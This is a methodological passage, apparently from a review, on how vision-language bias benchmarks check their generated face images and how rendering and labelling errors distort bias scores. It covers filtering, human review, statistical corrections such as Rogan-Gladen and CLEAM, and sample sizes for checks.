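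The supplement doesn't say how many people judged the pictures or how often they agreed. The judges were apparently members of the team, and they knew the intended answer because they compared each picture with its caption. They found no racial failures in 1,200 pictures, 200 of which were supposed to show Latino people. Feliciano's coders, who were not told the answer, recognised only about 80% of real Latino people as Latino. Generated Latino faces are unlikely to be that much easier to recognise than real ones, so the judges probably passed any face that was compatible with its caption.

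The paper reports that the last filter raised accuracy to 97.5%, the average of 99% for men and 96% for women. A separate table gives the same figures for CLIP's precision, which is how often CLIP was right when it labelled someone a man or a woman. That table covers 1,138 of the 1,200 pictures in the sample. The other 62 are 5.2% of the sample, the same share as the pictures in which people couldn't tell the gender. So the 97.5% may describe CLIP's gender labels on the clearer pictures, not the share of good pictures in the final dataset. The filter probably did improve accuracy, but it's unclear by how much.

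The 90.8% also doesn't measure how often Stable Diffusion shows the requested race and gender, because the first filter had already removed 87% of the race-and-gender sets. But it is the more relevant figure for the paper's main bias results, which used the pictures from before the last two filters. The team repeated the analysis on the final dataset and found largely similar results.

Accuracy per picture is also higher than the share of complete sets that are usable. If errors were independent, a set of 12 would be entirely correct 31% of the time at 90.8% accuracy and 74% of the time at 97.5%. Errors probably cluster in difficult occupations, so the true shares should be higher.

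Before the last filter, 12% of the pictures meant to show Middle Eastern women did not show the requested gender, compared with 1% for Indian women and none for Middle Eastern men. A comparison of gender bias across races would therefore use less accurate pictures for Middle Eastern women than for the other groups.

Changing the requested race sometimes changed more than the person. "Football player" produced American football for white, Black and Latino people, and soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. A VLM that answers differently for the Indian player may be reacting to the sport. In pictures of hairdressers, sometimes the client had the requested race and the hairdresser didn't. The team also tried religion, but dropped it because Christians, atheists and agnostics looked nearly identical and the generator distinguished most other religions by race.

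### Editing only the face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with real photographs to limit what could change. They took 48 pictures of people in six occupations and used Google's Nano Banana Pro to edit each face to show ten combinations of race and gender. The resulting dataset, FOCUS, has 480 pictures, and the clothes, pose and background should be the same in all ten versions of each photograph.

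The paper reports that race and gender were both correct in 97.9% of cases. According to its appendix, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled "a subset of images", and its labels matched the intended gender every time and the intended race 97.9% of the time. The paper doesn't give the size of the subset. It could be as small as 48 images with one mismatch, in which case the true rate could be as low as about 89%. GPT-4o apparently chose the labels itself instead of confirming a given one, which is the better method, but the result doesn't show whether people would see the same groups. People and software often confuse two of the five races, Latino and Middle Eastern, with others.

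Chen and colleagues checked more thoroughly for unwanted changes. On average, pixels changed about six times as much inside the face as outside it. A VLM classified 12.1% of the edited faces as having a different expression from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Removing those faces had little effect on the models' preferences about whom to approach for directions.

Face editing can also create mismatches, such as a man's face on a woman's body. The team compared pictures where the edited gender matched the original person's with pictures where it didn't. The gap in estimated salary between men and women was 11.2% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, so mismatched bodies don't explain most of the gap. But within each group, the men and women come from different source photographs, so the comparison loses the control that the dataset was designed to provide.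 The difference between 11.2% and 14.8% could be due to the photographs.

The team also tested a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, on 12 of the photographs, and the result is more worrying. They measured the gender gap in each occupation for three VLMs on two questions. In three of the six combinations of VLM and question, the VLM favoured the same gender with both editors' pictures in only half of the occupations. Much of this may be noise because there were so few photographs, but it is still a reason to distrust any result for a single occupation that depends on one editor's pictures.

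### Checks by people

*StylisticBias* has by far the largest manual review. It starts from 500 generated faces and changes one feature at a time, for a total of about 25,000 pictures. *StylisticBias* reports that people reviewed 90% of the pictures and passed 98% of them. They checked whether the person's demographic group was plausible, whether it was still the same person, and whether the intended change had worked without side effects. The team regenerated the failures and checked them again, so 98% is the pass rate before these repairs. If the unreviewed pictures failed at the same rate, about 50 of them would be bad, too few to matter much.

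The paper doesn't report the number of reviewers, how often they agreed, or a separate pass rate for ethnicity. "Plausible" is also a lenient standard, as with the captions in *SocialCounterfactuals*.

*Edu-MMBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its reviewers better. It tests for bias in educational decisions using portraits of students generated with DALL·E 3. GPT-5.2 first checked the portraits and suggested corrections for regenerating bad ones. Two paid experts in educational psychology then judged the results independently, and 10.53% of the candidate portraits were removed. Of those removed, 22.2% (about 2.3% of all candidates) didn't match their labels, for example in ethnic features. Most of the others had visual defects.

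The experts' kappa for whether to keep a picture was 0.87. If each rejected about a tenth of the pictures, they agreed on nearly 98% of them. This kappa does not measure whether they agreed on which group a picture showed. The paper gives the final number of pictures as 1,350 in one place and 1,450 in another.

*Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) tests whether VLMs jump to conclusions about two people in a scene. For example, a picture shows a man and a woman, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers generated 50 candidate pictures per character and had a VLM from Alibaba's Qwen family discard those with several people, hidden faces, nudity or a cartoon style. The Qwen model also labelled age, gender and race, so that the two characters could match on everything except the attribute being tested. Annotators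 then removed pictures that didn't fit the character's description, but the paper doesn't report how many annotators there were or how many pictures they rejected.

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest check, though it covers social norms rather than gender or ethnicity. It tests whether VLMs understand norms in 16 countries, using pairs of pictures that differ in one behaviour. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate with four fish in one picture and three in the other. Four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for "death". The team recruited 212 annotators from the countries concerned, and three judged each pair. They rated how well each picture matched its prompt and decided for themselves whether the behaviour was appropriate, inappropriate or neutral.

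Only 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs (about 39%) passed, even though software had already removed poor pictures. The other pairs were not necessarily generator failures, because a pair was also dropped if the annotators reached no majority, gave both pictures the same label or thought the pictures showed different norms. Norms are also harder to judge than gender.

The best feature of this design is that the final labels come from the annotators. Every pair was supposed to include one neutral picture, but the annotators labeled neither picture neutral in 14.6% of the final pairs. Labels copied from the prompts would have been wrong for at least those pairs. A benchmark about ethnicity could likewise label a face "white" if most viewers see it as white, whatever the prompt requested.

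| Benchmark | Who checked | How many | Did they know the intended label? | Result, and when it was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals, by Howard and colleagues | Unnamed judges, apparently the team | 1,200 pictures | Yes | 90.8% correct before the last filter; 97.5% reported after it |
| FOCUS, by Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | Unstated share of 480 | Apparently not | 97.9% correct after editing; no removals reported |
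| *StylisticBias* | Unstated number of people | 90% of about 25,000 | Yes, for the change they were checking | 98% passed, before failures were regenerated |
| Edu-MMBias, by Li and colleagues | GPT-5.2, then two experts | About 1,500–1,600 candidates | Yes | 89.5% kept, after corrections prompted by GPT-5.2 |
| Melange, by Rezaei and colleagues | A Qwen model, then annotators | Unstated | Yes, for the annotators | No pass rate |
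| NormViz, by Yerukola and colleagues | 212 annotators, three per pair | 8,456 pairs | They saw the prompt but chose the label | 38.6% kept, after automatic filtering |

The percentages can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because they measure different things at different stages. None of the five benchmarks about social groups reports how often several people, unaware of the prompt, saw the intended gender and ethnicity in the final pictures. That would be the most useful figure, and a few hundred pictures would be enough to estimate it. Even a small share of final pictures that don't show the intended attributes can bias a comparison between groups.

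### Filters may keep only typical faces

A filter for recognisable attributes removes failures, but it can also remove pictures of people who belong to the group and don't look typical of it. Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures of Latina women, and the benchmark keeps only the 40 that a filter recognises as Latina. Many of the other 60 may be realistic pictures of Latina women whom strangers would take for white or Black.

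This could change the result. If a VLM rates the 40 typical-looking women ten points lower than white women, and the other 60 only two points lower, the average gap is 5.2 points. The filtered benchmark would show a gap of ten points, which exaggerates the bias against Latina women as a group. It could also understate the bias if a model rates ambiguous faces lower than typical ones.

The rule in *SocialCounterfactuals* is fairly lenient about race. A set of 12 pictures can pass if CLIP fails to recognise the race of up to three people, so a set could pass even if CLIP recognised neither of the two Latino people. The rule for gender allows no misses, so one androgynous person is enough to remove all 12 pictures.

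Filtering can remove occupations that the model struggles to draw, as well as unusual faces. In the sample that Howard and colleagues examined, Stable Diffusion failed to draw male midwives or male maids of any race. Filtering cut the list of occupations from 260 to 158, and neither job remained. Both are strongly stereotyped, so a test of gender bias would ideally include them.

*StylisticBias* deliberately made a similar choice. Before testing any models, the team excluded features that were hard to see or that the generator drew badly, including braids on men and several kinds of piercing, which left 15,726 pictures. Excluding them makes sense for measuring which visible features matter most, but the remaining features will probably have a larger average effect than the full range would.

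Some builders also tried to avoid stereotypes. Chen and colleagues told the editor to avoid exaggerated racial traits, and 14.1% of the pictures removed from *Edu-MMBias* were removed for explicit stereotypes. Neither step guarantees a realistic range of faces. To test whether typical looks affect the results, researchers could have people rate how typical each face is and report bias separately for more and less typical faces.

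### When the filter is also being tested

Howard and colleagues used CLIP to choose the pictures and then tested CLIP along with five other models. Each model received a neutral query, such as "a construction worker", and ranked the pictures. For the 12 highest-ranked pictures, the team calculated a skew for each group:

$$\text{skew} = \ln\frac{\text{group's share of the 12 pictures}}{\text{group's share if all groups were equally common}}$$

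If three of the 12 images show Asian men, whose equal share would be one, their skew is ln 3, or about 1.10. A model's score for an occupation is the highest skew of any group.

The first filter could make CLIP look fairer than it is. Suppose CLIP associates doctors so strongly with white men that it gives a good picture of a Black female doctor a score of only 0.18 against its caption. The filter removes the whole set, but would keep it if that picture scored 0.25. CLIP is therefore tested mainly on sets where it already matches the pictures of every group to their captions. The filter doesn't use the other models' scores, so it doesn't favor them in this way.

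CLIP had one of the two lowest overall skews, which fits this explanation. But FLAVA, which wasn't used in the filtering, did about equally well. OpenCLIP and LaCLIP, which have much the same design as CLIP, were far more skewed, so any advantage doesn't seem to extend to similar models. The results also changed little after the last filter, which suggests that this second use of CLIP introduced little bias. That comparison can't rule out bias from the first filter, which had already been applied to both sets of pictures.

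The paper acknowledges that CLIP may introduce bias, but argues that nobody could check 5.4 million pictures by hand, that filtering improved accuracy, and that training on the dataset made several models less skewed. These are good reasons to filter the pictures and use them for training, but they don't show that the ranking of the tested models is fair. A direct test would be to filter the candidates again with a different model and check whether CLIP keeps its position in the ranking.

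Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. GPT-5.2 checked the portraits for *Edu-MMBias* and was then one of the ten models tested. It was one of the two most neutral models in a test of implicit associations, but the other, LLaVA-v1.6, had not checked the portraits. *Melange* used a Qwen model to filter its characters, and 12 of the 23 models it tested are also Qwen models.

### An unrecognisable cue tests nothing

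The best argument for these filters is that a VLM can't discriminate based on an attribute it doesn't detect. If it detects no difference in ethnicity between the Latina doctor and the white doctor, equal answers don't show that it would treat them equally if it did detect one. Pictures with clear attributes therefore make the test more sensitive.

*Melange* has the best evidence on this point because it checked its pictures with models it tested. For every scenario, seven of the VLMs had to pick which of the two people had the attribute in question, for example who looked wealthier. Average accuracy was 99.7% for gender, 93.8% for race, 86.2% for socioeconomic status and 84.8% for religion. Guessing would be right half the time, so these scores somewhat overstate how clearly the pictures show the attributes. If the models guessed whenever they didn't recognise the attribute, 93.8% would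 mean that they recognised race in about 88% of the scenarios, and 84.8% that they recognised religion in about 70%.

Rezaei and colleagues point out that a face can't show religion, so the generator must have added visible signs such as headwear. The religion scenarios therefore partly test how a model responds to a headscarf. The researchers also caution that they didn't control facial expressions or clothing colour.

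The models recognised the attributes about equally well, with overall accuracies between 90.5% and 93.1%, and the Qwen models had no clear advantage. Failure to recognise the attributes therefore can't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the neutral answer in 89.8% of these scenarios and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in only 8.0%.

This supports using clear pictures, but not necessarily discarding the others. A model may respond to darker skin even if it cannot name the person's ethnicity, so a face it mislabels can still reveal bias. In real use, VLMs also process pictures of many people whose ethnicity is hard to guess, and how they treat those people matters too. Builders can keep the ambiguous pictures and report results both for all pictures and for those where the tested model recognises the attribute. When Rezaei and colleagues did this, the share of neutral answers differed by only about one percentage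 point between the two sets.

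## How rendering and labelling errors change a bias score

Averaging over thousands of pictures doesn't remove errors that mostly go in the same direction, whether they come from the classifier or the generator. Researchers can calculate how much such errors change a bias score if they know the error rates.

### What an imperfect classifier reports

Suppose that a share $p$ of the people a generator draws are women, and that a classifier correctly labels a share $\alpha_0$ of the women and a share $\alpha_1$ of the men. Its count of women consists of the women it recognises and the men it mistakes for women:

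$$\hat p = p\,\alpha_0 + (1-p)(1-\alpha_1)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true share from the measured one:

$$p = \frac{\hat p - (1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, applied the same idea to image generators and called their method CLEAM. Their main example is StyleGAN2, a face generator that predates today's text-to-image models and takes no prompt. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 of its faces, and 64.2% were women. A classifier that had correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in real photographs counted only 61.0%. The correction recovers most of the difference:

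$$p = \frac{0.610 - 0.017}{0.947 + 0.983 - 1} = \frac{0.593}{0.930} \approx 0.638$$

The classifier was about 97% accurate on average, but the share it measured was off by 3.2 percentage points, or 4.98% of the true share. Teo and colleagues note that this relative error is larger than some published improvements in fairness, which ranged from 0.32% to 2.35%.

That comparison makes the published gains look more doubtful than they are. If a classifier has the same accuracies for two generators, the difference between its two counts is the true difference multiplied by $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. With a factor of 0.93, the classifier would understate an improvement by 7%, but it could not show one where none existed. The supplement by Teo and colleagues supports this. They remeasured one debiasing method and found that it lowered the share of the more common gender by 4.7 percentage points in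 the raw counts (from 72.7% to 68.0%) and by 4.8 points after correction (from 73.8% to 69.0%).

Comparisons between generators become unreliable when the classifier's accuracy depends on the generator. On the human-labelled faces, the same classifier correctly identified 94.0% of women and 98.4% of men from StyleGAN2, and 95.7% of women and 96.6% of men from StyleSwin, another face generator. If both generators produced 65% women, the classifier would label 61.7% of StyleGAN2's faces and 63.4% of StyleSwin's as women. A researcher could report this as a relative difference of nearly 3% between two equally biased generators.

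Whether a classifier overcounts or undercounts a group depends on the group's true share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the share at which the two kinds of mistake cancel, for AI models that grade text. For Teo and colleagues' classifier, they cancel when 24% of the faces are women's. The classifier overcounts women below that share and undercounts them above it.

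The effect can be larger with classifiers that audits commonly use. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic labellers with human labels for 6,000 pictures from three open generators. FairFace correctly labelled 98.7% of the men but only 88.3% of the women. At those rates, a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women would appear to draw 45% women.

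### Correcting for several groups

With more than two groups, the error in a bias score depends on both the classifier's accuracy on each group and which wrong labels it assigns. A confusion matrix records both. In the invented example below, each column shows how a classifier labels people from one group.

| Label | White people | Latino people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 40% | 0% |
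| Latino | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Black | 0% | 5% | 95% |

If $M$ is this matrix and $\mathbf{p}$ lists the true shares, the measured shares are $\hat{\mathbf{p}} = M\mathbf{p}$, and the correction is $\mathbf{p} = M^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{p}}$. If a generator draws 60% white, 20% Latino and 20% Black people, the classifier reports 62%, 18% and 20%, which is nearly right because its mistakes mostly cancel. If a generator draws 80% white people, no Latino people and 20% Black people, the classifier reports 72%, 9% and 19%. Inverting the matrix corrects the Latino share from 9% to zero.

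Teo and colleagues describe the version for three groups but test only attributes with two values. Adding groups requires far more human labels. FairFace's seven racial groups can be confused with one another in 42 ways, and estimating how often each happens requires enough labelled people from every group. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern people as Indian, and dropped both groups from its analysis. A confusion matrix might have allowed it to keep them. But if a classifier gives Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces nearly the same mixture of labels, no calculation can separate the two groups.

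### When the correction fails

The correction is only as good as the accuracies in it. Teo and colleagues treat these as known constants, so their margins of error cover only the random variation in the generated pictures. Lee and colleagues use a formula that also includes the uncertainty in the accuracies. For $n$ generated pictures, with accuracies estimated from $m_0$ women and $m_1$ men whom people have labelled, the variance of the corrected share is roughly:

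$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{p^2\alpha_0(1-\alpha_0)}{m_0} + \dfrac{(1-p)^2\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)}{m_1}}{(\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1)^2}$$

If a researcher had estimated the accuracies in the StyleGAN2 example from 100 women and 100 men, the corrected share of 63.8% would be uncertain by about 3.2 points in either direction, even with unlimited generated pictures. That margin is larger than the 2.8-point correction. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,000 labelled people of each sex.

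The correction magnifies errors more when the classifier is weak, because the denominator is smaller. If a classifier correctly labels 60% of the people in each of two groups, the denominator is 0.2, and the correction multiplies any error in the measured share by five. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which uses the same correction in drug discovery, warns that a weak classifier can make the interval too wide to be informative.

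The accuracies also have to hold for the pictures in the audit. The women and men in the labelled sample must be about as hard to recognise as those in the audit, but their proportions can differ because the formula uses a separate accuracy for each group. Teo and colleagues found that, for their face generators, accuracies measured on real photographs were close to those on generated faces. A researcher who measured accuracy on portraits and then audited scenes in hospital wards would have less reason to expect a match.

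Correcting counts with error rates that don't fit the data can make a result less accurate than leaving the counts uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with AI judges that graded two language models' answers to biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the raw judgements put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The shared rates were wrong because the judges were much worse at grading one model's answers. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but produced intervals too wide to use. Face classifiers are usually far more accurate than these judges were, at least for gender, but the same arithmetic would apply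 to an audit that compares two generators.

Some measured shares are impossible under the assumed accuracies. If a classifier is assumed to mislabel 5% of men as women but labels only 3% of all people as women, the formula returns a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which is reasonable when the true share may be tiny, but the assumed accuracy may also be wrong. A count of zero is a bigger problem because it leaves the formula nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers had confirmed 23, and the formula could not recover any of them. A VLM that never uses the label "Latino" would cause the same problem.

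Finally, the two-group formula has no category for pictures in which gender can't be determined. Lyu and colleagues' annotators couldn't determine it in 12.5% of the pictures, because these showed several people, no people, or someone from behind. CLIP still labelled all of these pictures male or female.

One variant of CLIP keeps a picture only if its confidence in the label is at least 90%. It correctly labelled 98.2% of the clear pictures it kept, but it discarded 81% of all clear pictures. The bias score in this study is the difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, divided by their total and averaged over all prompts. With this filter, the score for the generator Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 was 27% too high, which moved it from the least biased of the three generators to the second most biased.

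The size of the remaining sample probably explains some of this. Lyu and colleagues made 20 pictures per prompt, and the filter kept an average of about three clear ones. Even a generator that draws men and women with equal probability rarely produces an exactly even split, so it scores about 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.50 with three. The distortion is greatest for generators with little bias, which fits the large error for Dreamlike. Any audit that uses this kind of score should therefore compare generators on equal numbers of usable pictures.

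### When benchmark pictures show the wrong group

In generated-image benchmarks, researchers often take each image's group label from the prompt instead of using a classifier. If an image doesn't show the requested group, the effect on the bias score is much the same as that of a labelling error.

Suppose a VLM rates how competent people look. Its average score is $\mu_A$ for pictures in which viewers see group A and $\mu_B$ for pictures in which they see group B, so the true gap is $D = \mu_A - \mu_B$. Viewers see group B in a share $e_A$ of the pictures that the researcher meant to show A, and group A in a share $e_B$ of those meant to show B. The averages for the two intended groups are:

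$$(1-e_A)\,\mu_A + e_A\,\mu_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-e_B)\,\mu_B + e_B\,\mu_A$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the measured gap:

$$D_{\text{measured}} = (1 - e_A - e_B)\,D$$

For example, suppose the VLM gives men an average of 70 points and women 60. If 1% of the pictures of each sex look like the other sex, the averages are 69.9 and 60.1, and the measured gap is 9.8 points. If 31% of the women look like men and 3% of the men look like women, the averages are 69.7 and 63.1, and the gap shrinks to 6.6 points. These rates come from the scenes with the strongest defaults in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, where 31% of counter-stereotypical requests produced the stereotype and the rate of the opposite failure could be at most about 3%.

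| Role | Women who look like men | Men who look like women | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1% | 1% | 10 | 9.8 |
| Mover | 31% | 3% | 10 | 6.6 |
| Mover, if the VLM is more biased here | 31% | 3% | 14 | 9.2 |

If the true gap is ten points for both movers and clerks, the VLM appears about a third less biased for movers, only because the generator often failed to draw women in that job. If the true gap for movers is 14 points, the VLM is 40% more biased for movers than for clerks, but the benchmark would still show less bias for movers. The failures also make bias harder to detect, because a gap that has shrunk to 66% of its true size takes about 2.3 times as many pictures to distinguish from chance.

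Experiments on people have the same problem when participants don't read the instructions. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) shows in simulations that keeping all participants in their assigned groups pulls the estimated effect towards zero, because the average includes people who missed the treatment.

The formula for the gap assumes that the VLM assigns the person in each picture to the same group as the viewers do. It also assumes that the VLM scores a picture that was meant to show a woman but shows a man the same as a picture that was meant to show a man and does. The second assumption may not hold if the prompt changed the picture in other ways. For instance, a generator asked for a woman mover might draw a slim man with a small box, and the VLM might rate him lower than the other men. The measured gap would then shrink less than the formula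 predicts.

The formula also holds only if failures are unrelated to the size of the gap. Suppose half the scenes in a benchmark have a true gap of 18 points and the other half a gap of two, for an average of ten. If $e_A + e_B$ is 30% in the scenes with the large gap and zero in the rest, the benchmark measures an average gap of 7.3 points. The formula would give 8.5 if applied to the average $e_A + e_B$ of 15%. Failures could plausibly be more common where the gap is large, because a generator and a VLM that learned from similar pictures may have their strongest stereotypes about the same jobs.

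### Pictures that show neither group

The formula also assumes that every picture shows one of the two groups. In the strongest-default scenes of *IMPLICIT-Bench*, about 15.5% of the counter-stereotypical requests produced pictures that showed neither attribute. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the shares of such pictures among those meant to show A and B, and let $\mu_N$ be the VLM's average score for them. The measured gap becomes:

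$$(1-e_A-e_B)\,D \;-\; n_A(\mu_A-\mu_N) \;-\; n_B(\mu_N-\mu_B)$$

If the VLM scores unclear pictures halfway between the two groups, each one reduces the gap half as much as a picture of the wrong group. But a VLM may well give an unusually low score to someone with a hidden face. The next table adds 15.5% unclear pictures to the women movers and keeps the other error rates the same. The last column assumes that the VLM has no gender bias and gives all clear pictures 65 points on average.

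| Average score for unclear pictures | Measured gap if the true gap is 10 | Measured gap if the true gap is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 11.3 | 5.4 |

Pictures that show the wrong group can hide a bias but, under the assumptions above, can't create one. Unclear pictures can either hide or create a bias, so researchers should count the two kinds of failure separately. They can check the VLM's average score for the unclear pictures to see which way the result has moved.

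### What a check of the pictures can establish

Suppose people check 100 pictures and find no failures. If the true failure rate is $f$ and the pictures are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-f)^{100}$. That chance is about 5% when $f$ is 3%, so the check can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of pictures, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 pictures without a failure.

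A check that finds no failures in 100 pictures per group is often good enough for a single comparison. Even if the true failure rate were 3% in both groups and every failed picture showed the other group, a ten-point gap would appear as 9.4 points.

Pictures from one matched set are not independent, however. If a person in the original scene faces away from the camera, all the edited versions will probably be unclear. Suppose the 100 pictures are ten versions of each of ten scenes. If the versions of a scene always succeeded or failed together, the check would contain only ten independent results, and a failure rate of 26% could still produce no failures. Real sets should fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of pictures is

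$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of versions per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures in the same scene. With a correlation of 0.3, the 100 pictures are worth about 27 independent ones, and the upper limit is around 10%.

When a check finds failures, researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the failure rate by repeatedly resampling whole scenes at random and recalculating the rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole scientific papers in this way, rather than individual pairs of review comments. The method can't estimate the uncertainty when a check finds no failures, because every resample also has a failure rate of zero.

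An overall pass rate can also hide a high failure rate in one combination of role and group. Suppose a benchmark has 20 roles, two sexes and 50 pictures of each combination. If 31% of the pictures of female movers fail and 1% of the pictures in every other combination fail, about 98% of all pictures still pass. A random check of 100 pictures has a nearly even chance of including no failed picture of a female mover. The pictures of Middle Eastern women in Howard and colleagues' sample are a real example.

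Checking the same number of pictures from each combination works much better. Nine pictures from each of the 40 combinations, only 360 in total, would give a 96% chance of catching at least one failed female mover. About three of the good combinations would probably also produce a failure by chance. A larger second sample from every combination with a failure would distinguish these good combinations from the bad one.

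### Discarding, regrouping and correcting

The simplest remedy for failed pictures is to discard them. If the labels are perfect, discarding the failed pictures of movers restores the ten-point gap, provided that the VLM treats the remaining pictures as it would treat those from a better generator. An imperfect check still helps considerably. If it catches 80% of the failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the good pictures, about 9% of the pictures of women it keeps still look like men, and the measured gap rises from 6.6 to 9.1 points. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* likewise found in simulations that keeping only the participants who pass an imperfect check leaves some bias.

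Discarding a failed image of a woman but keeping the man from the same scene breaks the match between the groups, so researchers should drop or regenerate the pair. Filters that require a person's group to be recognisable may also keep mainly typical-looking people. Lyu and colleagues reduced that risk by using separate tools to judge whether one person was clearly visible and to decide that person's gender. Their combined method kept 97.5% of the clear pictures, removed 83% of the unclear ones, and brought every bias score within 1.3% of the human result.

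Another remedy is to analyse pictures by perceived group. If the prompt asked for a woman and viewers see a man, the picture counts as a man. This keeps more pictures, but it can create a false gap when failures are more common in some roles. Suppose a VLM has no gender bias and rates clerks at 70 and movers at 50. The benchmark has 100 pictures of each sex in each role, with the failure rates from the earlier example. After regrouping, it contains 100 female clerks but only 72 female movers, and 100 male clerks but 128 male movers. Women now average 61.6 points and men 58.8, only because a smaller share of the women are movers. Comparing women with men within each role, and then averaging over the roles, removes this false gap.

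Regrouping also depends on accurate labels for every picture. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) tested a similar case on datasets of people by replacing their real group membership with predictions. Its confidence intervals for the fairness of other models were badly wrong when the predictions were less than 90% accurate. Human labels for gender are usually more accurate than that, but automatic labels for ethnicity may not be.

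The third remedy is to keep the images and divide the measured gap by $1 - e_A - e_B$. For the movers, 6.6 divided by 0.66 gives the true ten points. But the failure rates are estimates. If a check of 100 female movers finds 31 failures, the true rate could be from about 22% to 40%, and the corrected gap could be from 8.8 to 11.6 points. Dividing by 0.66 also increases the random error in the VLM's scores by half.

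Researchers need a separate correction for each role. A shared correction would use the average failure rates across clerks and movers, which are 16% for women and 2% for men, and so divide both measured gaps by 0.82. The corrected gaps would be 12.0 points for clerks and 8.0 for movers, and the false difference between the roles would remain.

Economists and political scientists call this division an instrumental-variable estimate. It assumes that the word "woman" in the prompt affects the VLM's answers only through the gender that viewers see. The example of the slim man with the small box violates that assumption. In the simulations for experiments on people, such estimates stayed badly biased when the corresponding assumption failed, even when the checks were almost perfect.

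For a benchmark small enough to label by hand, discarding incomplete pairs is the cleanest choice when failures are rare, and regrouping within roles keeps more pictures when failures are common. Statistical correction is more useful for output audits, which can involve millions of pictures, because people only need to label a few hundred from each group, drawn from the same generators and prompts. None of these methods works for a role in which the generator always draws a man, because discarding and regrouping both leave no pictures of women, and the correction divides by zero. The researcher then has to use another generator or real photographs.
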